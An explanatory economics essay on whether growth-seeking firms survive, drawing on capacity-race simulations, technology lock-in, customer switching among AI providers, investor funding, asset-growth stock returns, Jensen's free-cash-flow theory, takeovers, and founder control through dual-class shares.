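A firm that races for size must build capacity before it knows how large the market will become. Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007), in *Getting Big Too Fast*, simulated two firms selling a new product similar to a camcorder. Each firm's costs fall by 30% each time its cumulative output doubles. An aggressive firm cuts its price and aims for at least 80% of the market. A conservative firm aims for half, and settles for less if it expects to have too much capacity.

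In one version, firms can adjust capacity instantly. In the other, adjustment takes a year on average, and firms forecast demand by assuming that recent growth will continue. Sales peak after about 20 years in the slow market and after about six in the fast one. The table shows the present value of a firm's profit over 40 years, in billions of dollars.

| Market | Both conservative | Aggressive against conservative | Conservative against aggressive | Both aggressive |
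|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, instant adjustment | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Fast, instant adjustment | 7.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Slow, delayed adjustment | 3.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 | −7.0 |
| Fast, delayed adjustment | 1.9 | −1.7 | 0.2 | −19.7 |

With instant adjustment, aggression is more profitable whatever the rival does, although both firms would earn more if both held back. In the slow market, where adjustment is delayed, aggression is more profitable only if the rival yields. The figures for this case fit a game of chicken better than the prisoner's dilemma that Sterman and colleagues describe, in which each firm should be aggressive regardless. A firm facing an aggressive rival earns $0.9 billion if it yields and loses $7 billion if it fights. A firm therefore has an advantage if its rivals know it will never yield, as in the models of strategic delegation, unless it meets another firm like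 itself.

In the fast market, the conservative policy is better against either kind of rival. Both firms keep building capacity as sales approach their peak, and when orders fall, the aggressive firm uses less than half of its capacity. It still gains the cost advantage it wanted, with unit costs 57% lower than its rival's by the end of the simulation, but it has lost $1.7 billion overall.

If investors cover the aggressive firm's losses, it ends up larger and more efficient than its rival, even though the expansion was a bad investment. The simulation leaves out bankruptcy, which could stop the firm before it reached that position. Sterman and colleagues suggest that a cautious firm could let rivals expand aggressively and buy them cheaply when they fail.

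The size of the losses depends on the assumptions. Aggressive expansion looks worse because the simulated firms cannot use spare capacity for another product, but it also looks better because rivals cannot copy what a firm learns. The forecasting errors are realistic. In an earlier experiment by Mark Paich and John Sterman, participants still failed to predict the peak in sales after extensive practice.

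Sterman and colleagues give JDS Uniphase, a maker of fiber-optic equipment, as a real example. It expanded rapidly in the late 1990s and had few serious rivals. After demand collapsed, it cut 81% of its workforce and its share price fell by 99%. It lost about $60 billion between 2001 and 2003.

### Do inferior products stay on top?

An early lead is worth less if customers later switch to better products. Arthur's best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose inventor arranged the letters to stop early typewriters from jamming. Arthur cited a report that the Dvorak keyboard, introduced in 1932, was 35% faster. But Cantner and Vannuccini describe a 2013 paper in which Neil Kay argues that QWERTY was the better design from the start and would win again if history were rerun.

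Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that a result can depend on history without being harmful lock-in. The result may be as good as any other, or people may discover a better option only after choosing, so that nobody made an avoidable mistake. A market has clearly failed only if people could have known at the time that another choice was better and could have secured it. Liebowitz and Margolis found little evidence of such cases.

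Differences among customers also limit lock-in. Cantner and Vannuccini cite a result by Andrea Bassanini and Giovanni Dosi that competing technologies can share a market if buyers' preferences differ enough, even if the benefits of adoption grow without limit. In Arthur's model, a group of buyers who would pay $1 million more for B would keep it on the market for a very long time.

In a 2009 study of 19 categories of personal-computer products and services, Gerard Tellis, Eden Yin and Rakesh Niraj found that market leadership changed often, usually after changes in quality. Network effects also mattered, but they tended to strengthen the advantage of the better product. Spending heavily to gain customers is therefore risky if the product is not yet good enough to keep them.

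### Scale and switching among AI providers

Companies that sell access to AI models could benefit from all of these effects, but their leads have often been short. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten leading models in December had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months before December. Leads are probably shorter on OpenRouter than elsewhere because it makes switching unusually easy.

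Early leaders have not kept their cost advantages either. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of matching the performance of 2023's best models has fallen about a thousandfold. Open-source models, which other companies can run and modify, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Scale may matter more in research, since training a model costs the same however many customers use it. The number of model creators on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but most newcomers made open-source models, and the number making closed models barely changed.

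Consumers also switch often. Mark Egan and colleagues studied US card payments and estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year, and that switching increased around major model releases (reported in Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

Other data show more loyalty. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* reports six-month retention of 80.4% among people who paid for ChatGPT but not for Anthropic's Claude, and 72.5% among people who paid for both. If customers kept leaving at the same rate, the 80.4% would fall to about 65% after a year. That estimate may be too high because the data can miss cancellations. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites bank data suggesting that subscriptions are becoming "stickier."

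These differences greatly affect how much a provider should spend to win a customer. Suppose a subscriber brings in $30 of profit in each year they stay after the first. At an 8% cost of capital, those later years are worth about $7 if 20% of subscribers stay each year, $21 if 45% stay, and $150 if 90% stay.

Business customers may be harder to win away. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others put over 90% of their usage on a single model. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained popular on OpenRouter even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Claude's users may have valued qualities that the test did not measure, or they may have built their software around it.

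Software that carries out tasks using AI could raise switching costs further, because a company may have to rebuild it to change providers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August 2026 survey in which 69% of 75 businesses using OpenAI's tools for building such software made OpenAI's platform their main one, while 38% of 45 businesses using Anthropic's tools made Anthropic's their main one. The samples are small, and a company's main platform may not be hard to leave. Large customers still have some bargaining power. Palazzolo, in *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, found that many of them renegotiated their annual contracts with AI developers.

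Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets AI companies' prices as a sign that they are putting adoption and growth before short-term profit. A firm maximizing long-term profit would do the same if its customers were likely to stay or if serving them lowered its later costs. But if a provider loses $50 in the first year to win the subscriber described above, and only 45% of subscribers stay each year, the later profit of $21 would not cover the loss. Unless the extra customers brought some other benefit, the provider would be growing at its owners' expense.

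## Whether outside investors fund growth-seeking firms

A firm whose expansion doesn't pay for itself needs outside money. Friedman allowed that a firm that fails to maximize returns could survive on such money, so his conclusion follows only if investors refuse to provide it. The models of retained earnings had no outside investors. Blume and Easley added them in the last part of their 2002 paper.

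### Investors who foresee returns correctly

In this version of the model, owners can make loans and put their savings into any firm. Each firm pays all its revenue to its investors in proportion to what they put in. If every investor correctly foresees prices, nobody funds a firm that offers less than the best available return. As long as each technology has at least one profit-maximizing firm, firms that do not maximize profit receive no funding and never operate.

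When owners can invest in other firms, less efficient firms lose the advantage that patient owners gave them. In the earlier example, a firm that turned each dollar into $1.07 outgrew one that turned it into $1.10, because its owner reinvested more. If that owner could invest in the rival, he or she would put the savings there instead. The patient owner would still accumulate most of the wealth, but the more efficient firm would use it.

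Blume and Easley write that "the market gets it right from the outset," so Friedman's prediction comes true without any firm having to fail.

Investors who correctly foresee a project's low return may still fund it if the company already owns a profitable business. The original firm in the running example earns $120,000 a year. If it paid out all its earnings and never grew, investors who require 8% would value it at $1.5 million. Suppose its managers want $500,000 for a project that will earn 5%, or $25,000 a year. The project is worth only $312,500 to these investors, but the enlarged firm would earn $145,000 a year and be worth $1,812,500. The managers can therefore raise the money by selling new investors about 27.6% of the whole firm. The new investors get their 8%, and the existing owners lose $187,500.

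This cannot happen in Blume and Easley's model, where investors share revenue strictly according to the capital they supply. In an actual company, it depends on whether the existing owners can stop the managers from issuing the shares. Investors may also fund weaker firms because the best firms cannot use all the money investors have, as in Dutta and Radner's model.

### When investors disagree

Firms that do not maximize profit can also raise money from investors who overestimate the firms' returns. The firms' survival then depends on whether those investors lose their wealth.

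Blume and Easley return to the economy of cups and saucers and add a third firm, a saucer maker that produces only 80% as much as the efficient one from the same inputs. One investor mistakenly puts 87.5% of savings into the cup maker and 12.5% into the inefficient saucer maker. The other always forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone had correct beliefs. At those prices, the two efficient firms offer equal returns, so this investor has no preference between them. Blume and Easley assume a formula that divides the investor's money between the two firms based on the investor's wealth.

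The table applies their formula to one period in which the second investor, here called the forecaster, starts with 90% of the wealth.

| | Forecaster | Mistaken investor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth at the start | 90% | 10% |
| Savings put into the cup maker | 24% | 87.5% |
| Savings put into the efficient saucer maker | 76% | 0% |
| Savings put into the inefficient saucer maker | 0% | 12.5% |
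| What $1 of savings becomes | $0.90 | $3.00 |
| Share of wealth one period later | 73% | 27% |

Too little money goes into making cups, so they become scarce and expensive. Each dollar invested in the cup maker returns $3.41, while a dollar invested in the efficient saucer maker returns 11 cents. The mistaken investor wastes some money on the inefficient firm but gains far more from backing the cup maker.

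Blume and Easley calculate that the forecaster must start with more than 99.9% of the wealth to take over the economy. Otherwise, the mistaken investor's share keeps moving between about 29% and 62%, and the inefficient firm receives new money every period.

The example proves that investors' errors can keep an inefficient firm in business indefinitely, but it gives little reason to think this is common. The forecaster still expects equal returns after one firm has paid more than thirty times as much as the other, and most people would revise that forecast. The result also depends on the formula. Blume and Easley mention that other formulas of the same type lead the economy to the efficient outcome from any starting point.

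They also consider an investor who always forecasts correctly, whatever other investors do. If this investor and a mistaken one save at the same rate, and the mistaken one funds only firms that do not maximize profit, the mistaken investor's share of wealth falls toward zero. But this could take a long time. If the two start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, and the correct investor earns 10% a year while the mistaken one earns 8%, the mistaken investor still has about 29% of their combined wealth after 50 years.

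Blume and Easley doubt that anyone could forecast so well. In one of their examples, a mistaken investor moves all their money from one firm to another every thirteenth period, and the correct investor must foresee each switch and offset it exactly. Assuming that such a person exists doesn't explain how anyone could learn to predict the switches.

Accurate beliefs help investors survive in a *complete* market, where people can bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley explain in their later survey that investors trade away income in futures they think impossible for more income in the futures they expect, so those who thought the actual future impossible end up with nothing.

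When markets are incomplete, investors with accurate beliefs can lose wealth relative to optimists. If optimists push up the price of an asset, its future return falls. An accurate investor may sensibly respond by saving less, while the optimists keep saving. This could help growth-seeking firms even more than the cups-and-saucers example suggests, because enthusiasm about a firm's growth would both attract money and discourage better-informed people from saving.

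### What shareholders in growing companies have earned

If investors regularly overestimate expanding firms, they should pay too much for the shares and earn low returns afterward. Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie reported in 2004 that shares of companies that sharply increased their capital spending later had low returns. In *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) found a similar pattern using growth in total assets, which include cash, unsold goods and money owed by customers as well as buildings and machines.

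Researchers sorted US companies outside finance into ten groups by asset growth each year from 1968 to 2003. LeCompte, in a summary for investors, reports that shares in the slowest-growing group returned 9.1% the following year after adjustment for risk, while shares in the fastest-growing group returned −10.4%. These averages count every company equally, so small companies strongly affect them. When larger companies are given more weight, the gap falls from 19.5 percentage points to 8.4.

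Later tests found the same pattern over longer periods and in other countries. *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Schill, 2015) reported that it lasted up to five years after the growth. *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models* (Cooper, Gulen and Ion, 2018) extended the US data to June 2016 and still found it among very small, small and large companies. The investment-research site CXO Advisory describes a study of 43 countries from 1982 to 2010, which found that the effect generally held outside the United States too.

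One critic attributed much of the gap to faulty data and new financing. According to the abstract quoted in Alpha Architect's *What Is behind the Asset Growth and Investment Growth Anomalies?* (2015), the standard database left out the returns of shares when they stopped trading on an exchange, which made shrinking companies look like better investments than they were. The poor returns of expanding companies came largely from those that had issued large amounts of debt or shares in the previous year. After accounting for both, the critic found that growth had no separate effect on returns.

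This weakens the claim that shareholders lose whenever a company grows. But only companies that raise outside money matter to Friedman's argument, and even by the critic's account, their shareholders did badly.

Growth-seeking firms get investors' money before those investors see low returns, so the low returns may not penalize the firms. Suppose a company's shares sell for 25% more than they are worth. The company raises $100 by selling shares worth $80 and spends it on a project worth $85. The project loses $15, but the existing owners gain $5 because the new investors lose $20. Owners who cared only about their own wealth would approve the expansion.

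### Risk or mistaken prices?

The low returns may reflect a low cost of capital rather than a mistake. A company whose shareholders accept lower returns finds more projects worth funding, so it invests more. Suppose a project costs $100 and pays $6 a year forever. It is worth $120 to a company whose investors require 5%, and $75 to one whose investors require 8%. Only the first company expands, but both sets of shareholders can get the return they expected.

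*Overreaction to growth opportunities* contrasts this discount-rate explanation with the view that investors overreact to growth and pay too much for it. A gap remains after adjustment for risk, and the discount-rate explanation can account for it only if the usual adjustments miss some of the risk that investors care about.

The 2018 paper by Cooper and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that investment causes the pattern. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang had used the discount-rate argument to justify a model of stock returns that measured investment by asset growth. That model failed to explain 5 of 35 known patterns in returns. It failed on 15 when Cooper and colleagues replaced asset growth with spending on plant and equipment, but on only 8 when they used growth in current assets other than cash, such as unsold goods and bills customers have not yet paid.

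If low required returns worked by encouraging investment, spending on plant should have been a better measure. The finding also makes asset growth a poor measure of growth-seeking. A company that spends its cash on a factory does not increase its total assets, while one that cannot sell its products may increase them a lot. The fastest-growing companies also included more young firms than the slowest-growing ones, and many of them may have been pursuing profitable opportunities.

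Evidence on forecasts fits overreaction better. Alpha Architect also quotes a study of the US market as a whole, in which high asset growth coincided with analysts' optimistic forecasts and was followed by disappointing results and low returns. This suggests that at least some of the money for expansion came from people who expected too much, but it cannot show how much went to firms seeking growth at the expense of profit.

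### Capital that outlasts a boom

Investors' mistakes can have lasting effects because companies use the money to build things. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an AI boom in which investors overestimate returns for a while and prices later fall, but the economy may still keep the capital they paid for.

Let q be the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. The capital stock grows at the rate:

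ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. If δ is 5% a year and ψ is 0.2, the capital stock stays constant when q is about 1.28 and grows by 5% a year when q is about 1.65.

The economy has two possible resting points, one with little capital and one with a lot. AI systems do work that people used to do, so as companies install more of them, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. These owners save more as they become richer and settle for lower returns. In the long run, the return they require is:

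ρ / (1 + θW)

W is investors' wealth, ρ measures their impatience, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6%, they require a return of 4% when θW is 0.5 and only 2% when it is 2. A rich economy can therefore maintain a capital stock whose returns would be too low for investors in a poorer one.

Between the two resting points lies a threshold. If investors value capital correctly, an economy that starts with little capital never crosses it. A temporary belief in extra returns can take the economy across by raising prices and investment. In Caballero's model the extra returns never arrive, and investors gradually learn this. If they initially expect an extra return of x₀, then after t years they expect:

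x₀ / (1 + ht)

The number h measures how fast they learn at the start. Suppose the boom continues only while investors expect at least 3% a year extra, and they begin by expecting 6%. If h is 0.1, the boom lasts ten years, and capital growing at 5% a year increases by 63%. If h is 0.5, the boom lasts two years and capital increases by only 10%. (In the full model, the belief needed to sustain the boom falls once companies begin to deploy AI.)

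If capital crosses the threshold before investors learn, prices eventually come down but the economy continues toward the high-capital resting point. If investors learn first, prices collapse and the capital stock gradually shrinks to its original level. Wages never fall below their starting level in either case. The owners of capital bear the cost, because they consume less while they finance the boom and never receive the extra return they paid for.

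Caballero's numerical examples are illustrations and are not fitted to the actual economy. The result holds only if AI can replace a great deal of labor and owners save much more as they grow richer. The model also treats all capital as a single asset and gives every investor the same beliefs, so it cannot predict which firms survive a boom.

Investors' errors could nonetheless determine which firms and plants exist, even if the investors lose their money. Suppose optimistic investors put $10 billion into data centers that turn out to earn $400 million a year after all costs. When the company that built them fails, a buyer who requires an 8% annual return pays $5 billion for them. The original investors lose half their money, but the data centers stay open and rivals must compete with them. The growth-seeking policy may still end, because the buyer can run the data centers to maximize profit.

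The policy's effects may last longer when size lowers costs. In the earlier example of increasing returns, a firm with 30% of the market needed about 25 years of heavier reinvestment to reach the share at which its costs fell below its rival's. If overoptimistic investors paid for faster expansion, the firm could reach that share before they discovered their mistake, and it would no longer need their money.

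## Free cash flow, empire building and takeovers

A company with a profitable business can expand without raising money from investors. Its managers decide how much profit to pay out, and shareholders who disagree can sell their shares but cannot force a payout. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers use this freedom to make their companies too large. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on conflicts between managers and owners the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

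### Why managers keep the cash

*Free cash flow* is the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least the cost of capital. By definition, shareholders could earn more on this money elsewhere. But managers gain power from a larger company, and their pay tends to rise with its sales. Companies that reward middle managers with promotions also must grow to create new posts. And managers who pay out their cash may later have to raise money from investors, who will examine their plans.

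Jensen expected these motives to lead to *empire building*, meaning expansion into projects or acquisitions that earn less than the cost of capital. He thought the danger was greatest in companies with high profits and few good projects, because competition for customers puts little pressure on them. A young company with many good projects usually has no free cash flow.

Suppose the original firm of the running example still earns $120,000 a year but has run out of good projects. Its managers keep 80% of the profit every year and invest it at 5%, so profit and payouts both grow by 4% a year. The first payout is $24,000. Investors who require 8% value the firm at that payout divided by the gap between their required return and the growth rate:

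24,000 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $600,000

As before, the firm would be worth $1.5 million if it paid out everything and stopped growing. The managers have destroyed 60% of its value. But the firm never makes a loss and its profit rises by 48% in ten years, so neither its bank nor its competitors give the managers a reason to stop.

Managers could promise higher dividends, but they can break that promise later. Jensen considered debt a stronger commitment, because lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. Suppose the firm borrows $1 million at 8% and gives the money to its shareholders. Interest now takes $80,000 of the yearly profit. Even if the managers go on putting 80% of the remaining $40,000 into weak projects, the shareholders have $1 million in cash and shares worth $200,000, twice what they had before. (This ignores taxes and the risk of default, which is now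 real: if profit falls by more than a third, it no longer covers the interest.)

Share prices moved as Jensen's theory predicts. In the studies he summarized, prices rose by an average of 21.9% over two days when companies issued debt in exchange for their ordinary shares, and fell by 9.9% when they issued shares in exchange for debt. Tax savings explain part of this. Investors may also have taken the new debt as a sign that managers expected high profits.

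Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, then demand fell, which left oil companies with high profits and too much capacity. They kept exploring, although what they found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents at most for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses outside their expertise. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Phillips and Unocal cut back only when buyers threatened to take them over, while Arco did so voluntarily. Cutting back raised the three companies' market value by 20% to 35%. But the industry had just been through an extraordinary price shock, so the example doesn't establish how common such waste is.

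### A buyer who profits by stopping the expansion

The legal scholar Henry Manne described the takeover threat in a 1965 article, reprinted in part as *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (Manne 2009). At the time, economists studied mergers mainly as a danger to competition, but Manne treated control of a company as a valuable asset that people buy and sell. *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney 1999) reports that Manne credited Alchian with teaching him to look for markets in this way.

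Manne argued that bad management lowers a company's share price, and that a low price attracts buyers who think they can do better. If the firm above has 100,000 shares, each sells for $6 but would be worth $15 under managers who paid out all the profit. A buyer could offer $10 a share, dismiss the managers and stop the expansion. The buyer would pay $1 million for a firm worth $1.5 million, and would gain $400,000 if the bid cost $100,000 in fees. The old shareholders would gain $4 a share without organizing anything.

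When firms financed growth only from retained earnings, no outsider could penalize managers for reinvesting too much. In the market for corporate control that Manne described, reinvesting too much lowers the share price, which makes the firm cheaper for an outsider to take over.

The penalty applies only to severe waste, because shareholders expect a premium over the market price. Jensen reports average premiums above 50% when buyers took public companies private. If our firm put 40% of its profit, instead of 80%, into projects that earn 5%, its shares would sell for $12. A 50% premium would raise the price to $18, and nobody would pay that for shares worth at most $15. At this premium, a buyer could break even only if the managers put at least about 57% of profit into those projects.

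### Shareholders who wait

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, found a more basic difficulty, which is that shareholders may refuse to sell. Suppose you own a few of the $6 shares and expect the $10 bid to succeed. Your few shares won't decide the outcome, and they will soon be worth $15 if you keep them, so you refuse to sell for less. If every shareholder reasons this way, the buyer would have to pay the full $15 and would lose the $100,000 in fees, so it never bids. The managers stay, although every shareholder would have been better off selling at $10.

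A company's founders can prevent this by writing rules into its charter that stop holdouts from sharing in the gain. For example, the charter might let a successful buyer force the remaining shareholders to sell at the bid price, so they would gain nothing by waiting.

Quietly buying some shares before the bid also helps. Each share bought at $6 gains $9, so a buyer who already holds a little over 11% of the firm can cover the fees even after paying $15 for the rest. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that the free-rider argument can fail when nobody can be sure whether a bid will succeed. If a shareholder thinks the $10 bid has a 40% chance of succeeding, keeping a share is worth 0.4 × $15 + 0.6 × $6 = $9.60 on average, so selling at $10 is better.

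An investor can also buy a small stake and campaign for higher payouts instead of taking over the firm. But as *Activism and Takeovers* points out, the other shareholders still benefit without sharing the cost. An investor with 5% of our firm would gain at most $45,000 from a campaign that raised its value by $900,000.

### What companies did with spare cash

To test whether managers waste free cash flow, researchers need cases in which a company becomes richer without gaining new opportunities. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) uses lawsuit awards as such cases. It starts with 110 companies that won or lost awards in the 1980s and keeps 11 winners whose awards were large and concerned past events or products that no longer mattered to the business. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, was 22% of the company's assets.

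These companies had little reason to expand. Their median *Tobin's q*, the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets, was only 0.52, which suggests that investors expected another dollar of investment to be worth much less than a dollar. The table shows what the median company did in the following years.

| | Share of the award |
|---|---|
| Acquisitions of other businesses | 101% |
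| Share repurchases | 29% |
| Extra pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Increase in long-term debt | 15% |
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | 6% |
| Increase in dividends | 0% |

Each line is a separate median, so the figures do not add up to a single company's budget. In most repurchases, the company bought out large outside shareholders who might have challenged its managers. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. By one measure, the median company was worth $31 million less after three years than it would have been if it had put its investment money in an account that paid 10%.

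Eleven companies, several of them in financial trouble, are not representative of businesses in general. Blanchard and colleagues also think the managers wanted their companies to survive and stay independent, with themselves still in charge, rather than to grow for the sake of size. Acquisitions in this sample served both aims.

Lang, Stulz and Walkling (1991), in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, studied companies that bought others by making public offers to the target's shareholders. Among buyers with a low q, a sign of poor investment opportunities, share prices reacted worse to the bid when the buyer had more cash flow. Among buyers with a high q, cash flow made no significant difference. Investors therefore seem to have objected to purchases by cash-rich companies only when the buyer lacked good opportunities.

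If takeovers punish empire building, companies that make bad acquisitions should later attract bids themselves. *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?* (Mitchell and Lehn, 1990) found that they did. *The Value of Corporate Takeovers* (Mitchell, 1991) gives the details of the study, which covered 1,158 US companies. Of these, 280 made 401 large acquisitions between 1982 and 1986. The table shows share-price changes from five days before an acquisition was announced to 40 days after, adjusted for market movements.

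| | Buyers that became targets | Buyers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Large acquisitions | 113 | 232 |
| Average change in the buyer's share price | −3.4% | +3.3% |
| Acquisitions later sold off | 41% | 9% |

(The remaining 56 acquisitions were by companies in other situations, such as bankruptcy.) The bids caused part of the gap in the last row, since buyers broke up companies and managers sold businesses to defend themselves. But the share prices had fallen well before that, and they fell most for the acquisitions that companies later sold.

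The threat of a takeover can work even when the bid fails, as it did at Goodyear. The tire maker bought an oil company for about $800 million in 1983, and its shares fell 10% on the day it announced the deal. In 1986 the financier James Goldsmith tried to take over Goodyear and sell the oil business. Goodyear fought him off by adopting much the same plan. It sold most of its oil assets, borrowed heavily and bought back half of its shares. When it announced a new tire plant in 1988, its share price rose more than 4%. The takeover pressure thus shifted Goodyear's growth from oil to tires.

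### Does takeover select for profit or size?

In the same study, however, about 28% of the companies that made large acquisitions received a takeover bid or agreed to a friendly one, compared with about 45% of the companies that made none. Companies that made bad acquisitions were more likely to become targets than other buyers, but buyers as a group were less likely to become targets than companies that made no large acquisitions. The comparison is rough because a company that disappeared early in the period had less time to buy anything, and the figures do not adjust for company size.

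Ajit Singh studied takeovers of British listed companies in a 1971 book and a 1975 article. He found that companies that were taken over were somewhat less profitable on average than survivors, but the two groups overlapped so much that profitability was a poor guide to which companies would be taken over. A large company with low profits was more likely to stay independent than a small company with high ones. A manager who feared a takeover might therefore do better to expand than to become more efficient.

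Large companies are hard to buy because few bidders can raise enough money. Mitchell notes that high-risk bonds weakened this protection in the United States in the 1980s by letting bidders buy companies several times their own size. Singh's finding that size protects companies from takeover comes from an earlier British market, so it may overstate that protection when bidders can borrow easily.

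Spending can protect a company from takeover even when it adds little value. Suppose a firm has $500,000 in cash and a business worth $1 million. A buyer who pays $1.5 million can recover a third of the price from the firm's cash. If the managers spend the cash on an unrelated business worth $300,000, the firm is worth less, but a buyer can no longer use its cash to pay for the bid. Three of the 11 companies Blanchard and colleagues studied made no significant acquisitions after their windfalls, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that when wasteful companies are doing the buying, even a manager who would otherwise serve shareholders may waste money to stay independent.

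Takeovers can thus select for profit or for size, depending on who makes the bids. A buyer like Goldsmith makes money by shrinking a bloated company. An empire builder that uses its own free cash flow to buy a well-run rival spreads the behavior that Manne expected takeovers to remove. Jensen recognized both kinds of takeover and wrote that takeovers are both evidence of the conflict between managers and shareholders and a solution to it. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews the research and concludes that the takeover market produces no meaningful benefits. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the cases of Goodyear and the oil companies, but those companies were among the clearest examples of waste.

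### Managers protected from takeover

If managers want to build empires and fear of takeover restrains them, they should expand when the threat weakens. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested this using laws that 30 US states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made hostile takeovers harder by barring a buyer from selling the target's assets or merging with it for three to five years without the board's consent. Buyers had often relied on asset sales to repay their loans.

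A state's anti-takeover law protected companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company gained protection, but both plants faced the same local economy.

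Protected companies did not build empires. The share of plants that were new each year fell by about two percentage points, from nearly 7%, and the share that closed or changed hands also fell by about two points, from 9%. These changes roughly canceled out, and neither the companies' size nor their capital spending changed significantly. The one sign of empire building was a rise of roughly 10% in white-collar employment at headquarters. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff, while productivity and profitability declined. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that managers may prefer a quiet life, avoiding the conflict of closing old plants and the effort of starting new ones.

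Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that antitakeover laws hurt performance only in industries with weak competition. In those industries, costs and wages rose, but spending on plant, growth in assets and the number of acquisitions did not. Competition for customers appears to partly substitute for the threat of takeover, though mainly by keeping managers alert rather than by restraining expansion.

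These results are better evidence about ordinary managers than the studies of acquisitions are, because, as Bertrand and Mullainathan point out, looking only at companies that make acquisitions overstates how common empire builders are. But their result does not rule out that managers expand partly to avoid takeover. If they do, a law that protects them from takeover removes both a reason to expand and a restraint on expansion, and the two effects could offset each other. The quiet life also does not explain Jensen's oil companies well, since their managers kept drilling and bought new businesses. A small number of managers may be determined to expand while most would rather be left alone. A market that rewards size would make the first group more important than their numbers suggest.

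### Buybacks and data centers

Large technology companies now have more cash than the oil companies had, and many of them are spending it on data centers for AI. According to its annual results, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares and $53 billion on capital investment in 2024. In 2025, its buybacks fell to about $46 billion and its investment rose to $91 billion. Over the same two years, Meta's buybacks fell from about $30 billion to $26 billion while its investment rose from $39 billion to $72 billion. At the start of 2026, Alphabet planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion.

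Much of this fits Jensen's description of an empire. Advertising brings both companies large profits that have not been competed away, and their managers can spend the money without having to persuade outsiders. As with the oil companies, some of that money would otherwise have been paid out to shareholders. Shareholders of companies that expand their assets rapidly have also tended to earn poor returns afterward.

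Yet a company that finds better projects should cut its buybacks. If AI data centers earn more than the cost of capital, the money spent on them is not free cash flow. Investors value both companies at far more than the book value of their assets, and Lang and colleagues found no penalty for cash-rich acquirers with such high valuations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the high value may come from advertising and be a poor guide to returns on the next data center. It may also reflect an AI boom in which investors expect too much.

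How much the data centers must earn depends on how long they last. At an 8% cost of capital, $100 billion of equipment that wears out in five years must bring in about $25 billion a year after running costs. If it lasts ten years, about $15 billion is enough. The requirement is also lower if the spending protects existing profits. If a company would lose $10 billion a year to rivals by staying out of AI, equipment with a five-year life would need to earn only $15 billion a year in new profit. But an empire builder could make the same argument, and outsiders would find it hard to check what the company would have lost.

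Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, but Jensen's argument that debt restrains managers applies when a company gives the borrowed money to its shareholders. Borrowing to expand gives managers more money to control. It still lets lenders judge the company's plans and commits future cash to interest, so it restrains later expansion more than the current one.

If returns disappoint, a profit maximizer would cut its spending and resume buybacks, while an empire builder would look for reasons to continue. Until then, the high spending is compatible with both readings.

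### Founders whom nobody can outvote

Disappointed shareholders at Alphabet and Meta could not bring in a buyer like Goldsmith. Both companies have *dual-class* shares, some of which carry more votes than others. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's, although they own much smaller parts of the companies.

A share normally carries both a claim on income and a vote, which Grossman and Hart (1987) distinguish in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*. Suppose the founder of our wasteful firm owns 10,000 of its 100,000 shares, and each of the founder's shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founder then has 100,000 votes and the other shareholders have 90,000. A buyer who acquired every other share still could not stop the expansion.

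Ending the expansion would raise the firm's value by $900,000, of which the founder would get $90,000. A founder who values running a growing company at more than $90,000 will keep expanding, and the other shareholders will bear 90% of the cost. If all shares had equal votes, the buyer could ignore the founder's wishes.

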